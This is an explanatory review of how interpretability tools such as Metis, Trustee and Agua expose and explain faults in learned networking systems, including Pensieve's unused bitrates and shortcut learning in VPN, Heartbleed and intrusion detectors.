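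Meng and colleagues consider the behaviour more harmful and describe the penalty for the switches on the 3,000 kbps link as drastic. Their own scores for a 1,300 kbps link are less damning:

| Controller on the 1,300 kbps link | QoE |
|---|---|
| Buffer-based rule | 1.050 |
| Metis tree | 0.986 |
| Pensieve | 0.983 |
| Throughput-based rule | 0.904 |
| robustMPC | 0.803 |

Pensieve scored 6 per cent less than the best rule but more than the other two. Even on the 3,000 kbps link, RobustMPC chose the right bitrate, 2,850 kbps, but lost points for stalls because it settled there before it had enough video in its buffer to absorb variations in chunk size. So Pensieve's policy was clearly not the best on a steady link, but these results don't show that avoiding two bitrates did much harm on ordinary connections, where bandwidth keeps changing.

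### Three guesses at the cause

Meng and colleagues suggest that the training method caused the problem. If four bitrates give fairly good results early in training, the controller becomes increasingly likely to choose them and gets fewer chances to learn how well the other two work. It then settles on a policy that no small change improves, although a better policy exists.

In an appendix, Dethise and colleagues suggest that Pensieve's behavior on the 3,000 kbps link may instead have arisen because its training did not include similar conditions. They report that a large share of the connections in the training recordings suited the missing bitrates, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. Real connections fluctuate, so a perfectly steady one may still have been unlike anything in training.

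Dethise and colleagues guessed that the entropy term often included in this type of training might favour using fewer actions. Entropy measures how evenly the controller spreads its probability over the actions. In Pensieve, however, Mao and colleagues added the term to encourage exploration, so it pushes the policy towards higher entropy. They reduced its strength from 1 to 0.1 over 100,000 iterations, so it might have become too weak to keep all six bitrates in use, but it is unlikely to have made the controller stop using two of them.

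All three explanations remain hypotheses, because neither group retrained Pensieve with, for example, a stronger entropy term or steady connections to see whether it would use the two bitrates it had avoided.

### Repairing the tree instead of the network

Meng and colleagues repaired the tree by changing the data it learned from, a fixed list of states and chosen bitrates. They repeated the rare examples of 1,200 and 2,850 kbps until each bitrate made up about 1 per cent of the list, then built a new tree. The earlier resampling step could not have done this, because it favours states in which a mistake does more harm, however common the chosen bitrate is. They could instead have changed the reward to penalize uneven use of bitrates and retrained the network, but that would have taken hours or days, and the new network might still have avoided the same bitrates.

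The repaired tree's QoE was about 1 per cent higher than the original network's on average. On one of the two sets of recordings, made on 3G mobile connections, it was 4 per cent higher at the 75th percentile. These gains are modest, in keeping with the fault's small effect on QoE. The repair repeats examples taken from the network, so it depends on the network having chosen the missing bitrates, such as 2,850 kbps, at least occasionally and in suitable states.

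Metis helped with this repair by turning the policy into a data set that an engineer could edit. Nobody had to read the tree's rules, and rebuilding the tree took less than a minute.

Editing the rules directly can be harder. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2025) edited a tree with 31 leaves and 14 inputs from PiTree, an earlier tool that also converts video controllers into trees. The tree did well on slow connections but did worse than simple hand-written rules on fast 5G ones, apparently because it was slow to raise the bitrate. The researchers removed one test and made the branch below it always choose the highest bitrate. They expected better results on 5G, but average QoE fell from 3.81 to 3.77. On slow connections it fell from 0.88 to 0.87, a negligible difference given how widely the scores varied.

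Jia and colleagues made only this one edit, and they wanted to show the need for a more comprehensible tree. It is still a useful warning, because they misjudged what the change would do even though they could follow every step of the tree's decisions. Their tool, ComTree, generates many trees with similar accuracy and uses language models to pick the one that seems easiest to understand. They used language models instead of human developers to compare the trees, so the comparison doesn't establish that people would edit the chosen tree more successfully.

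An even simpler stand-in is sometimes possible. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a learned controller for Facebook's web video platform. Plots of its policy showed that its choices depended almost linearly on throughput and buffer level, so the researchers replaced it with a linear function of those two inputs that engineers could check in full. The replacement worsened the average stall rate by 0.8 per cent. That difference matters at Facebook, where the learned controller had reduced stalls by 0.4 per cent compared with the existing rules. Dethise and colleagues also tried linear models for choosing bitrates and found lower QoE in preliminary tests.

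### Checking a rule over a whole range of states

Engineers can also state in advance how a controller should behave and have software search for exceptions. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* applies this approach to Pensieve. One of its rules is that a small rise in measured throughput, with all other inputs unchanged, should not make the controller lower the bitrate by three or more levels, such as from 1,850 to 300 kbps. For each such drop, verification software tries either to find a state in which it happens or to prove that none exists within a given range of inputs.

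The researchers checked two sizes of network at several points in training. In the larger one, violations became less common as training went on, but a few remained at the end, and after further training the network broke the rule in some cases that had earlier passed. The two networks earned almost identical rewards throughout, so the reward curves did not show these differences. When the researchers widened the search to the full range of every input, many checks reached the ten-minute time limit without an answer.

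These checks would not have caught the missing bitrates either. The step from 1,850 to 4,300 kbps skips only one bitrate, so it counts as a change of two levels, which is within the tolerance. An engineer who suspected a gap could use the same kind of software to check whether any state makes 2,850 kbps the most probable choice. Counting the bitrates chosen on ordinary traffic takes much less work and would have raised that suspicion.

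## Traffic classifiers: shortcuts that a ranking can expose

A traffic classifier labels network traffic, for example as harmless or as part of an attack. Other equipment may block traffic because of that label, so operators face the same decision about handing over control, even though the classifier doesn't choose actions itself. In *Bootstrapping Trust in ML4Nets Solutions with Hybrid Explainability*, Elfandi, Sagalyn and colleagues give the example of a network that drops critical traffic after a model labels it malicious.

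Classifiers learn from labelled recordings, so their accuracy is easy to measure, but the test examples usually come from the same recordings as the training examples. If every recorded attack came from one computer, a model that recognizes that computer will score as well as one that recognizes attacks. This is *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a pattern that predicts the label in the data but has little to do with the task.

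Shortcuts are a symptom of *underspecification*, meaning that the training data and the accuracy score do not determine which of several patterns the model will learn. The CoinRun levels likewise did not determine which goal the agent would learn. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports experiments with five trained copies of the language model BERT, and concludes that shortcuts can result from this ambiguity and that a model's architecture does not make them inevitable.

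Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues built Trustee to look for such problems (*AI/ML for Network Security*, 2022). They used it to re-examine seven published models and found signs of a fault in each, though they call three of the faults only likely or potential.

### How Trustee works

Trustee extracts a surrogate decision tree from the model. It needs a data set, normally the training set, and a way to query the model on any input, but not the model's weights. It first replaces the labels in the data set with the model's outputs, so the tree learns to copy the model's mistakes too.

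Next, it draws a random sample (30 per cent of the data in the suggested settings), trains a tree on part of it, and compares the tree with the model on the rest. Wherever the two differ, it adds another copy of the case to the data, labelled with the model's output, so later samples contain more of the cases that trees get wrong. After 50 rounds, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity.

This tree may have hundreds of nodes, so Trustee keeps only the *k* branches that classify the most examples, where a branch is a path from the first test to a final label. The suggested *k* is 10. The cost-complexity pruning in Metis gave similar fidelity for trees of similar size, but Trustee's method lets the user choose directly how many branches to read.

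Trustee repeats the whole procedure ten times to produce ten pruned trees. It measures how often each pair of trees gives the same output, then returns the tree with the highest average agreement with the others. Jacobs and colleagues added this step after running the procedure 50 times on one model. Most of those trees agreed closely, but a few had an average agreement of only about 80 per cent. The step makes Trustee less likely to return an unusual tree, but it doesn't detect a mistake that all ten trees share.

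The final output is a *trust report*, which supports three checks:

- It shows the tree with the share of examples on each branch. If a few features classify nearly everything, the model may have learned a shortcut, or the task may be too simple to need machine learning.
- It helps the user study what happens when someone removes the top feature, retrains the model and extracts a new tree. Jacobs and colleagues treat unchanged accuracy as a strong sign of spurious correlations, meaning accidental links between features and labels. But legitimate features can also be redundant, as Pensieve's throughput readings are.
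- It plots the values of the main features, so that an engineer can judge whether they resemble traffic on a real network.

Jacobs and colleagues stress that someone who knows networks has to inspect the report and follow up anything suspicious, because the report does not give a diagnosis.

Pruning also leaves rare cases unexplained. Jacobs and colleagues argue that small branches often reflect overfitting and can be ignored, but a rare mistake may block important traffic. Elfandi and colleagues therefore propose adding branches based on explanations of individual decisions. They tried this on a model that detects network congestion. The extended tree labelled 99.5 per cent of 1,000 measurements correctly, while the model labelled 88.1 per cent correctly. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 114 measurements, so the tree explains the model poorly even though it detects congestion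 better.

### A VPN detector that used the wrong bytes

A virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through an encrypted connection. One of the re-examined models, a neural network from 2017, classifies recorded sessions as VPN or non-VPN, using each of the first 784 bytes of a recording as a feature. Its developers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9 per cent. Precision is the share of sessions given a label that belong to that class, and recall is the share of sessions in a class that the model labels correctly. The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1. Jacobs and colleagues obtained an F1 score of 0.955 in their rerun.

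Trustee's tree matched the network on every test case using only three tests, on bytes 43, 47 and 49. A ranking that lists bytes only by number would mean little to an operator, so the researchers checked what those bytes contained in the recordings. Non-VPN recordings always included an Ethernet header, which carries the hardware addresses of the sending and receiving machines. About 90 per cent of VPN recordings lacked this header, so everything after byte 39 was shifted.

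As a result, byte 49 meant different things in the two classes. In most VPN recordings it gave the transport protocol, with a value of 6 or 17. In non-VPN recordings it was part of a hardware address and usually had a higher value. The tree first tested whether byte 49 was at most 17, which separated most sessions without using any information about VPNs. Two of the non-VPN machines had low values in that byte, so the tree needed another test to identify their traffic.

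To confirm the explanation, the researchers overwrote the three bytes in the VPN recordings with values typical of non-VPN traffic. According to the tree, the network should then have misclassified every VPN session. Its score did not change, so they altered longer stretches of the recordings.

| Bytes altered | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
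| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The tree had perfect fidelity on the test data, but the network did not need any of the three bytes the tree used. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, a talk about the same work, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2023) identify byte 23 as another shortcut. This byte is part of the recording file, not the traffic, and encodes the link type. It is 1 for recordings with Ethernet headers and 101 for those without. Several bytes show that the header is missing, so a tree can match the network's predictions while using different bytes.

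The tree therefore misidentified the bytes the network needed, but it led the researchers to the fault in the data. Byte 23 is no better a basis than byte 49 for classifying traffic as VPN.

The larger alterations are harder to interpret. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a model tested on altered data may do worse because it has lost information or because it never saw such inputs in training. When they set the internet addresses to zero in the test data for two newer traffic classifiers, YaTC and NetMamba, F1 scores fell by 11 to 13 percentage points. Almost all of this loss disappeared when they made the same change in the training data. Some of the VPN detector's fall to 0.398 may likewise come from unfamiliar inputs. Recording new VPN sessions with Ethernet headers would be a more realistic test.

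### A Heartbleed detector that missed 1,000 attacks

Heartbleed is an attack on a flaw in encryption software. The attacker sends a short message with an overstated length, and a vulnerable server pads its reply to that length with data from its memory. CIC-IDS-2017, a public data set, contains recordings of Heartbleed and 12 other attacks alongside harmless traffic. Several research groups reported average precision and recall above 99 per cent for models trained on it.

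Jacobs and colleagues reproduced these results with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Its inputs were 78 statistics about each connection. They noticed that the test data contained as few as 3 examples of Heartbleed, compared with 680,000 of another attack, so they balanced the classes and retrained the forest before using Trustee. The decision tree that Trustee extracted from the forest had 899 nodes. After they pruned it to three branches, it identified every Heartbleed example by one feature, the size of the largest packet the server sent back.

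Large replies are how the attack works, so an expert who saw this feature at the top of a ranking might well have approved of the model. When the researchers removed it from the data set, however, the total time between the server's packets also separated Heartbleed from other traffic almost perfectly. The recordings showed that the attacker had kept the same connection open between messages, which produced high values for both features.

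The researchers then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool but closed the connection after each successful reply. The forest detected none of them. The researchers report that the largest packets were still about the same size, so the tree's main rule should have caught these attacks. The forest must have depended on something else, probably the long waits. As with the VPN detector, the follow-up test confirmed a serious fault but showed that the tree's explanation of it was wrong.

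Newer models have the same weakness. Beltiukov, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *netFound*, tested ET-BERT, YaTC and Pcap-Encoder, which learn general patterns from unlabelled traffic before training on a specific task. All three scored 99.99 per cent on the original Heartbleed data. When the researchers split the long connection into separate attacks, the scores fell to between 0 and 0.01 per cent. Their own model, netFound, scored 99.98 per cent on both versions.

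They also tested the models on Crossmarket, a data set of mobile app traffic in which a timestamp field identified the app. Removing the field cut ET-BERT's score from 99.82 to 32.83 per cent, YaTC's from 99.69 to 63.48, and Pcap-Encoder's from 97.18 to 86.99. netFound's score stayed at 65.38, so it was unaffected by this shortcut but still less accurate than Pcap-Encoder, which may have had other shortcuts left to use.

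### A header field that identified the attacker's computer

nPrintML, an intrusion detector that Jacobs and colleagues also re-examined, treats each bit of a packet's headers as a separate feature. The version trained on CIC-IDS-2017 has 4,480 features, and its F1 score was 0.999 in their rerun. The top tests in its tree used bits from the "time to live" field (TTL), a number that each router on a packet's path lowers by one so that packets cannot circulate forever.

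The sender's operating system sets the field's starting value. Most of the recorded attacks came from a computer running Kali Linux, which starts at 64, and the denial-of-service floods came from one running Windows 8.1, which starts at 128. The attackers were also outside the network where the harmless traffic originated. The field therefore identified the computers in this experiment but would not identify attackers in general.

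Removing the field did not solve the problem. The researchers deleted one prominent feature after another and retrained the model each time. Even with only the bits for optional TCP settings left, the model scored 0.990, and the new trees still separated the classes by single bits.

They then tested the original model on traffic from a university campus. Its F1 score was 0.722 for harmless traffic, 0.130 for port scans and zero for denial-of-service attacks. The campus traffic differed in many ways besides its TTL values, and its labels came from another detection system's alerts, so the test shows that the model did not transfer, but not why.

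For port scans, the tree suggested a specific reason. One branch tested a bit in the second packet's optional TCP settings, which is recorded as −1 when it is absent. The test's threshold showed that the model was detecting the absence of a second packet. Most scans in its training data consisted of one packet, while most of those on campus had two. A ranking would have listed the bit but not the threshold, so an operator might have wasted time working out what that TCP setting had to do with scanning.

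### When one feature is enough

A ranking can be more useful for classifiers like these than for Pensieve or the CoinRun agent. Packet headers follow published standards, so an engineer can often tell that a field should have almost no bearing on the label. If the ranking shows that the model depends heavily on such a field, the operator has reason to reject the model without working out how the other features combine or whether each raises or lowers the output. Pensieve's top-ranked input, the last bitrate, is a sensible one for a video controller, and in CoinRun a high score for the coin or the wall fitted more than one goal.

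The best evidence that a ranking can expose a shortcut comes from Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of netUnicorn*. They trained four kinds of model to detect repeated attempts to guess a website's password. Trustee put TTL at the top of the tree for all four. LIME and SHAP, applied to 100 randomly chosen connections, also ranked TTL first every time. The researchers traced the cause to their campus network, where almost all the computers that generated harmless traffic had the same TTL value.

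They do not consider the LIME and SHAP results conclusive on their own, because each explanation covers one connection and a person has to generalize from them. Trustee's tree also showed that TTL alone separated nearly all the training examples. Still, a ranking would have been enough to make an engineer suspicious, and the engineer would have had to investigate the network with or without the tree.

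Some features are harder to dismiss as shortcuts. Kitsune, another model that Jacobs and colleagues re-examined, gives traffic an anomaly score. In a recording of the Mirai attack, which takes over household devices and uses them to flood a target, the score depended mainly on the number of packets each device sent, which is a reasonable sign of a flood. But the recorded attack sent about six times as many packets per second as normal traffic, a gap that is unlikely in real networks. When the researchers spaced out some of the attack packets, the scores fell into the normal range. Someone has to know how large real attacks are to recognize this reliance on packet counts as a fault.

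### When the search finds nothing

Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that finding one such bias is enough to show that a model cannot be trusted, but that finding none does not show that it can be. An operator can trust a model only if it works under all the conditions it is likely to meet. A single realistic failure disproves this, but a tree that reveals no bias covers only the data used to extract it, and after pruning only the most common cases.

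Beltiukov and colleagues used each explanation of the password-guessing detectors to decide what data to collect next. They then retrained all four models and tested them on traffic between several commercial clouds.

| Training data | Top feature in the tree | F1 in training | F1 on cloud traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | TTL | 1.00 | 0.56 to 0.66 |
| More varied computers | Server's initial TCP window size | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.61 to 0.78 |
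| Slower attacks and more varied harmless traffic | Average size of the client's data segments | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.95 |

Once TTL stopped working as a shortcut, the models switched to the TCP window size, which limits how much data a computer may send before waiting for confirmation. Deleting TTL from the original data gave scores of 0.55 to 0.87 on cloud traffic, well below those of the best models trained on new recordings. The explanations were useful here because they showed the researchers what to change in the data.

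After the last round, neither the tree nor LIME and SHAP showed an obvious shortcut, but Beltiukov and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that none remain. When they generated the same kind of attack with a different program, the models missed more attacks and the average F1 score fell to about 0.85, a failure that the explanations had given no sign of. Adding examples from that program to the training data raised the score back above 0.9.

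In the 2025 editorial *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues report on nine models from eight papers, including those described here. They judge none of the models credible and trace every fault to the training data. But they found the papers through an informal survey and chose reproducible work with F1 scores close to 1, where shortcuts may be most common. They also developed Trustee, and the editorial has not been peer reviewed. Because every model failed, the results cannot show how often an expert using Trustee would reject a sound model.

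Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, object that tools like Trustee tie the diagnosis to one model and one explanation method. Their alternative, BiasSeeker, ranks header fields by how strongly each is associated with the label, before anyone trains a model. They applied it to 19 data sets. A person still has to decide which of the top fields are shortcuts, because a strong association may be legitimate.

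Wang and colleagues claim that any shortcut must be associated with the label, but fields that predict the label only in combination may each have no association with it. Suppose two bits are each 0 or 1 at random, and the label depends on whether they differ. Neither bit alone predicts the label, so both would rank at the bottom, although together they determine it. BiasSeeker also cannot show which suspicious fields a trained model uses.

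Yu and colleagues show that different measures of a field's importance can disagree. On one data set, the destination address was among the five most important fields in two-thirds of their rankings, but removing it and retraining did not reduce the score. On ISCXVPN, the data set behind the VPN detector, they trained a classifier on the destination port alone. Its score fell by 48 points when packets from the same connection were no longer allowed in both the training and test data, yet removing the port from the full classifier lowered its score by only 0.1 points. A field can be an effective shortcut by itself and still be unnecessary when other fields carry the same information.

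Their simplest test, which uses no ranking, divided ISCXVPN so that connections started by the same computer never appeared in both training and test data. YaTC's F1 score fell from 78.3 to 23.2 per cent, and NetMamba's from 72.6 to 23.6. An operator could run this check before trying any explanation method, but it would not identify which features were responsible.

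## Gelato: explaining one puzzling choice of bitrate

At one point in a recorded session, Gelato picked a low bitrate although the buffer was recovering. An operator watching the buffer might have expected a medium bitrate. In the Agua paper (2025), Patel and colleagues use this decision to compare two explanations. One is a decision tree from Trustee, the tool that exposed shortcuts in traffic classifiers. The other is from their own tool, Agua, which explains decisions in named concepts such as "volatile network conditions".

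Gelato has many more inputs than Pensieve. Its history contains 60 numbers, six for each of the past ten steps: the chunk's picture quality, size and download time, the buffer level, the QoE and any stalls. One test in the tree refers to "quality 10", so Puffer probably stores at least ten versions of each chunk, and the look-ahead over the next five chunks would then add at least 100 numbers. *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming* (Patel, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on Puffer covering 59 stream-years of television and over 280,000 users.

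### The path through the tree

Trustee's full tree for Gelato has 195 nodes and a depth of 13. The pruned tree has 61 nodes and a depth of 10, although a caption in the 2024 workshop paper by Patel and colleagues gives 65 nodes. To explain one decision, the operator follows the tests from the top of the pruned tree down to a bitrate. This path has seven nodes according to the Agua paper, but the slides from Patel and colleagues' 2025 talk list eight tests followed by an ellipsis.

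The thresholds in the slides are in scaled units. The right-hand column below converts them, assuming each value is a fraction of the maximum given in the paper's appendix (15 seconds of buffer, 3 megabits per chunk and 25 decibels of picture quality).

| Test on the slides | Threshold in ordinary units |
|---|---|
| Buffer, 1 step ago ≤ 0.911 | 13.7 seconds |
| Chunk size, 1 step ago ≤ 0.051 | 0.15 megabits |
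| Picture quality, 1 step ago ≤ 0.664 | 16.6 decibels |
| Chunk size, 3 steps ago ≤ 0.070 | 0.21 megabits |
| Buffer, 2 steps ago ≤ 0.463 | 6.9 seconds |
| Chunk size, 5 steps ago ≤ 0.114 | 0.34 megabits |
| Chunk size, 7 steps ago ≤ 0.230 | 0.69 megabits |
| Quality of version 10, 5 chunks ahead ≤ 0.417 | 10.4 decibels |

To get from this list to an answer, the operator has to do five things by hand:

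1. Undo the scaling. A buffer threshold of 0.911 means little until someone converts it to 13.7 seconds, which is close to a full buffer.
2. Line up the time steps. The tests jump from one step ago to three, back to two, and then to five and seven. In order of time, the limits on chunk size are 0.69, 0.34, 0.21 and 0.15 megabits.
3. Combine the features into a pattern. The limits tighten towards the present, which suggests that the chunks were shrinking as the connection got worse. But they are only upper limits, and a run of equally tiny chunks would pass all four tests. The operator has to look at the recorded values to find out which happened.
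4. Compare the chosen action with the alternative. This path ends at a low bitrate. To learn why Gelato did not choose a medium one, the operator has to find a nearby path that ends there and see where the two separate.
5. Judge intent. Nothing in the tree indicates whether a low bitrate was the right choice in these conditions.

The third step is also uncertain because a list of tests without the branches doesn't show whether this state passed them all. Decision-tree software commonly writes every test with "≤" and uses the branches to show whether a state passed.

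The first two steps are clerical. A short program could print the thresholds in seconds and megabits and sort them by time, which would make the slide much easier to read. The other three steps take some knowledge of streaming. An operator with a ranking from LIME or SHAP would probably have to do them too, without thresholds to help, although Patel and colleagues tried neither method here.

It is also unclear how well the printed path documents this decision. The 2024 workshop paper quotes the same opening thresholds for a different puzzle, in which Gelato chose a medium bitrate while the buffer was half full and falling. In the slides for that paper, Patel and colleagues present the path as the current answer to why a video is "only 480p". Two states can share the first few tests in a tree, but a complete path ends at only one bitrate. The Agua paper also refers once to the low bitrate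 as "medium", which looks like a leftover from the earlier version. The path is best read as a typical example of what Trustee produces.

### How Agua builds an explanation

Agua also trains a surrogate to imitate the controller, but this surrogate has to compute its output from a list of intermediate concepts. Building it takes five steps.

The first step is to choose the concepts. Patel and colleagues give a language model a survey paper about the task and ask it to summarize what influences a controller's decisions. They then ask it which concepts would lead to each possible output. An operator can add, edit or remove concepts, and a program drops any concept whose description is too similar to one already on the list. The researchers had to add to the language model's first draft of the list for streaming, which has 16 concepts, including "Rapidly Depleting Buffer", "Recent Network Improvement"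 and "Extreme Network Degradation".

Next, a language model describes each recorded state in words. It receives the numbers and the concepts, and fills in a template about how the network, the buffer and the upcoming chunks change over the history. These descriptions need checking. In the published example, throughput was at the top of its scale in all ten readings, but the model's closing list of relevant concepts included both moderate and high throughput. Agua deletes that list before using the description.

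The third step turns the words into labels. A text-embedding model, ε, converts a piece of text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Agua applies it to the description of state x and to each concept c, then computes their cosine similarity:

similarity = ε(x) · ε(c) / (‖ε(x)‖ × ‖ε(c)‖)

Agua labels a similarity below 0.2 "low", one from 0.2 to 0.6 "medium" and anything higher "high". A state whose description scores 0.7 against "Extreme Network Degradation" gets the label "high" for that concept. The label shows only that the two texts are similar, because no one has measured the degradation itself at this point.

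In the fourth step, Agua trains a small neural network, δ, to predict these labels. Its input is h(x), the numbers the controller computes internally when it processes the state, which are often called an embedding. Its output is a probability for each level of each concept, so 16 concepts with 3 levels each give 48 numbers. The controller's weights stay fixed.

Finally, Agua fits a linear map from the 48 probabilities to the controller's outputs:

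y = Wᵀ δ(h(x)) + b

Here y has one entry per bitrate, W contains the weights and b is a constant for each bitrate. A penalty on large weights discourages the map from using too many concepts at once. To explain a new state, Agua passes it through the controller's early layers, then through δ and the linear map. The contribution of probability j to bitrate i is

zⱼ = Wᵢⱼ δⱼ + bᵢ / 48

Computing an explanation is quick because it doesn't involve the language model. The low level of a concept has its own weight, so the absence of high throughput can count as a reason.

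The charts in the paper do not show these contributions directly. Agua first rescales them so that they are all positive and add up to p, the probability of the chosen bitrate:

displayed weight of j = p × exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₘ)

Suppose there are only three contributions, 3, 1 and −2, and p is 0.9. The displayed weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.005. The −2 counted against the bitrate more strongly than the 1 counted for it, but on the chart it just looks unimportant. An operator who wants to know which inputs counted against the bitrate would need the original contributions.

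### "Extreme Network Degradation"

Agua attributes the puzzling low bitrate mainly to "Extreme Network Degradation", with a small contribution from recent improvement. This is much easier to read than eight thresholds. It also suggests a plausible explanation, that Gelato gave more weight to the connection than to the buffer.

Patel and colleagues then checked the raw data and found that download times had risen from 1 second per chunk to 3 seconds, then fallen to 2 in the latest step, which fits both concepts. A chunk on Puffer holds about 2 seconds of video, so a 3-second download drains about 1 second from the buffer and a 2-second download leaves it level. Caution might therefore be sensible, because a larger chunk at the same speed would have started to drain the buffer again. An operator who plotted the ten download times could have worked this out without the tree or the concepts.

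The check doesn't rule out another cause for the tripled download time. Download time depends on chunk size as well as network speed, so Gelato could have requested chunks three times as large. That is less likely if the state passed the tree's tests on chunk size, in which case the tree would provide evidence that the concept chart lacks. "Extreme" is also a strong word for downloads of 3 seconds when the scale for that input runs to 20. The label came from the similarity of two texts, and nobody set a download time at which degradation becomes extreme.

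Both papers' descriptions of the path mention the buffer, chunk sizes and picture quality, but not download times. So the tree reproduces the choice from one set of inputs, while Patel and colleagues support Agua's explanation with another. Small chunks and a low buffer tend to accompany a slow network, so either set may be enough to predict the bitrate. Trustee's tree for the VPN detector likewise matched the detector while using bytes that the detector could do without. Finding out which inputs Gelato needed here would require changing only the download times and running the controller again, and the paper reports no such test.

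The wording of the concepts may also have strengthened the link between degradation and low quality. In the prompt that Patel and colleagues published, the entry closest to this concept is titled "Emergency Fallback" and describes sending the lowest-quality video when the network is in extreme trouble. Many other entries also mention the quality a controller would choose. If Agua compares states with these texts, some of the association between a concept and a bitrate existed before anyone trained the surrogate.

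The operator also asked why Gelato did not choose medium quality. Agua can produce a second chart for that bitrate, and its leading entries were avoiding large quality fluctuations, moderate throughput, and the absence of high throughput. Patel and colleagues conclude that Gelato would have chosen the medium bitrate if these had been more dominant. The chart doesn't fully support this conclusion, because some of these entries may have supported the low bitrate just as strongly. Because the map is linear, it would be easy to check by subtracting the contributions for one bitrate from those for the other.

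### What the fidelity scores measure

Patel and colleagues compare the surrogates by fidelity on unseen states. They built one version of Agua with GPT-4o and OpenAI's text embeddings and another with the open models Llama 3.3 and BGE-M3. The table gives results for Gelato and for LUCID, a neural network that detects distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood one target with traffic.

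| Model explained | Trustee, full tree | Trustee, pruned tree | Agua with Llama 3.3 | Agua with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelato | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.982 | 0.983 |
| LUCID | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

In 1,000 streaming states, the GPT-4o version would differ from Gelato about 17 times and the pruned tree about 51 times. LUCID's test set had 450 examples, so the pruned tree disagreed on about 10 and the full tree on about 4. The difference is much larger for the congestion controller Aurora.

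Agua has an advantage in this comparison because Trustee's tree starts from the raw inputs, while Agua starts from h(x), after the controller has done much of the computation. In Gelato, the last hidden layer before the output has 256 neurons. If Agua reads that layer, a linear map could reproduce the output almost perfectly without any concepts. The 48 probabilities can also carry more information than their names indicate, because small differences, such as between 0.61 and 0.64, may help the linear map predict the bitrate.

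Fidelity also doesn't measure whether the names are right. If someone swapped the labels "Extreme Network Degradation" and "Nearly Full Buffer" after training, every prediction would stay the same and fidelity would still be 0.983, but the explanation of the low bitrate would be nonsense. Whether the names are right depends on the descriptions and text similarities used in training.

The evidence that the names are correct is fairly limited. In an appendix that was not peer reviewed, the researchers filled in the template themselves for 16 streaming states and compared their results with the language model's. Recall of the top five concepts was above 0.72, meaning the two sets shared between three and four of the five on average. This is clearly better than the recall of about 0.31 expected from picking five of the 16 concepts at random. When the language model described the same state again,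 recall was above 0.8, which shows that the labels are fairly stable but not that they are correct.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that Agua's explanations, like the trees from Trustee and Metis, may not reflect the model's actual reasoning.

### Attack detection in expected terms

The results for LUCID show another weakness of a fixed list. Agua attributed LUCID's correct labelling of harmless traffic mainly to "Typical Application Behavior" and the absence of "Payload Anomalies". For SYN floods, in which an attacker repeatedly requests connections but never completes them, the leading concepts were "Payload Anomalies" and "Protocol Anomalies".

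Protocol anomalies make sense here, since the attacker breaks off the normal exchange. Payload anomalies are harder to understand, because the payload is the content of the packets and a request to open a connection normally has none. Patel and colleagues support both concepts by pointing to the large number of such requests, but that seems to fit "High Request Rates", another concept on the list, at least as well. They did not follow up by testing altered traffic.

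The language model drew the concepts from research literature on attacks, so the list contains the reasons an expert would expect. It has no entry for "sent from a computer running Kali Linux" or "recorded without an Ethernet header", the kinds of shortcut that researchers used Trustee to find in other traffic classifiers. If LUCID had learned such a shortcut, Agua would have had to express it through whichever listed concepts correlated with it, and the operator would have seen a plausible explanation. A tree or a ranking at least shows the suspicious field. An operator could add a concept for a shortcut to Agua's list, but only after suspecting that shortcut.

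The same limitation applies to Gelato, though less severely. None of the 16 concepts describes a habit such as never using a certain bitrate, so Agua would probably not have drawn attention to a fault like Pensieve's.

### How much the concepts cover

Niedermayer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much such a list leaves out. They applied their method to the concept lists for Gelato, LUCID and Aurora, using 5,000 inputs for each.

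Their starting point is a model's internal representation, a list of numbers zᵢ for each input i. Each concept has a vector in the same space, which marks the direction in which the representation moves when the concept is present. They project every zᵢ onto the space spanned by the concept vectors, giving ẑᵢ, and compare the variances:

completeness = variance of the ẑᵢ / variance of the zᵢ

Suppose the representation has two dimensions, with a variance of 9 along the first and 1 along the second. A single concept pointing along the first dimension has a completeness of 9/10, or 90 per cent, while one pointing along the second has 10 per cent.

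The authors expected large representations to score low, because much of their variance may be noise, so they added a second measure. It keeps only the main components, the directions in which the representation varies most. The score is the largest share of the total variance that these components can keep while the concepts still cover practically all of the variance they keep.

| Controller or detector | Concepts | Global completeness | Main components, in the text | Main components, in the chart |
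|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelato | 16 | 13.33% | 57.74% | 63.65% |
| LUCID | 10 | 12.67% | 62.89% | 57.95% |
| Aurora | 8 | 8.65% | 75.79% | 75.73% |

The text and the chart give different completeness values for Gelato and LUCID. The text probably swaps the two, since exchanging its values brings both within one percentage point of the chart. Either way, both systems have "moderate" completeness, which Niedermayer and colleagues define as 50 to 70 per cent.

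The global score of 13 per cent measures how much of the variance in Gelato's representation the concepts cover, so it doesn't mean that they miss 87 per cent of the reasons for Gelato's choices. The paper gives the size of the representation as 3,096 dimensions, of which 16 directions chosen at random would cover about 0.5 per cent of the variance on average, so the concepts do far better than chance. A direction may also vary a great deal without affecting the bitrate, and Niedermayer and colleagues note that their method may miss features that vary little but are critical to a decision.

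A more basic problem is that the higher scores may depend little on which concepts were chosen. Any two arrows on a sheet of paper can be combined to reach every point on it, unless they are parallel. For the same reason, 16 vectors projected onto the 16 main components will normally cover all of them, whatever the vectors mean. By the paper's definition, Gelato's score should therefore be close to the share of variance in its top 16 components, and 16 random vectors should score about the same. A test with random vectors would settle this, but the paper reports none for these three systems. Without one, the 57.74 or 63.65 per cent is weak evidence that Patel and colleagues chose good concepts.

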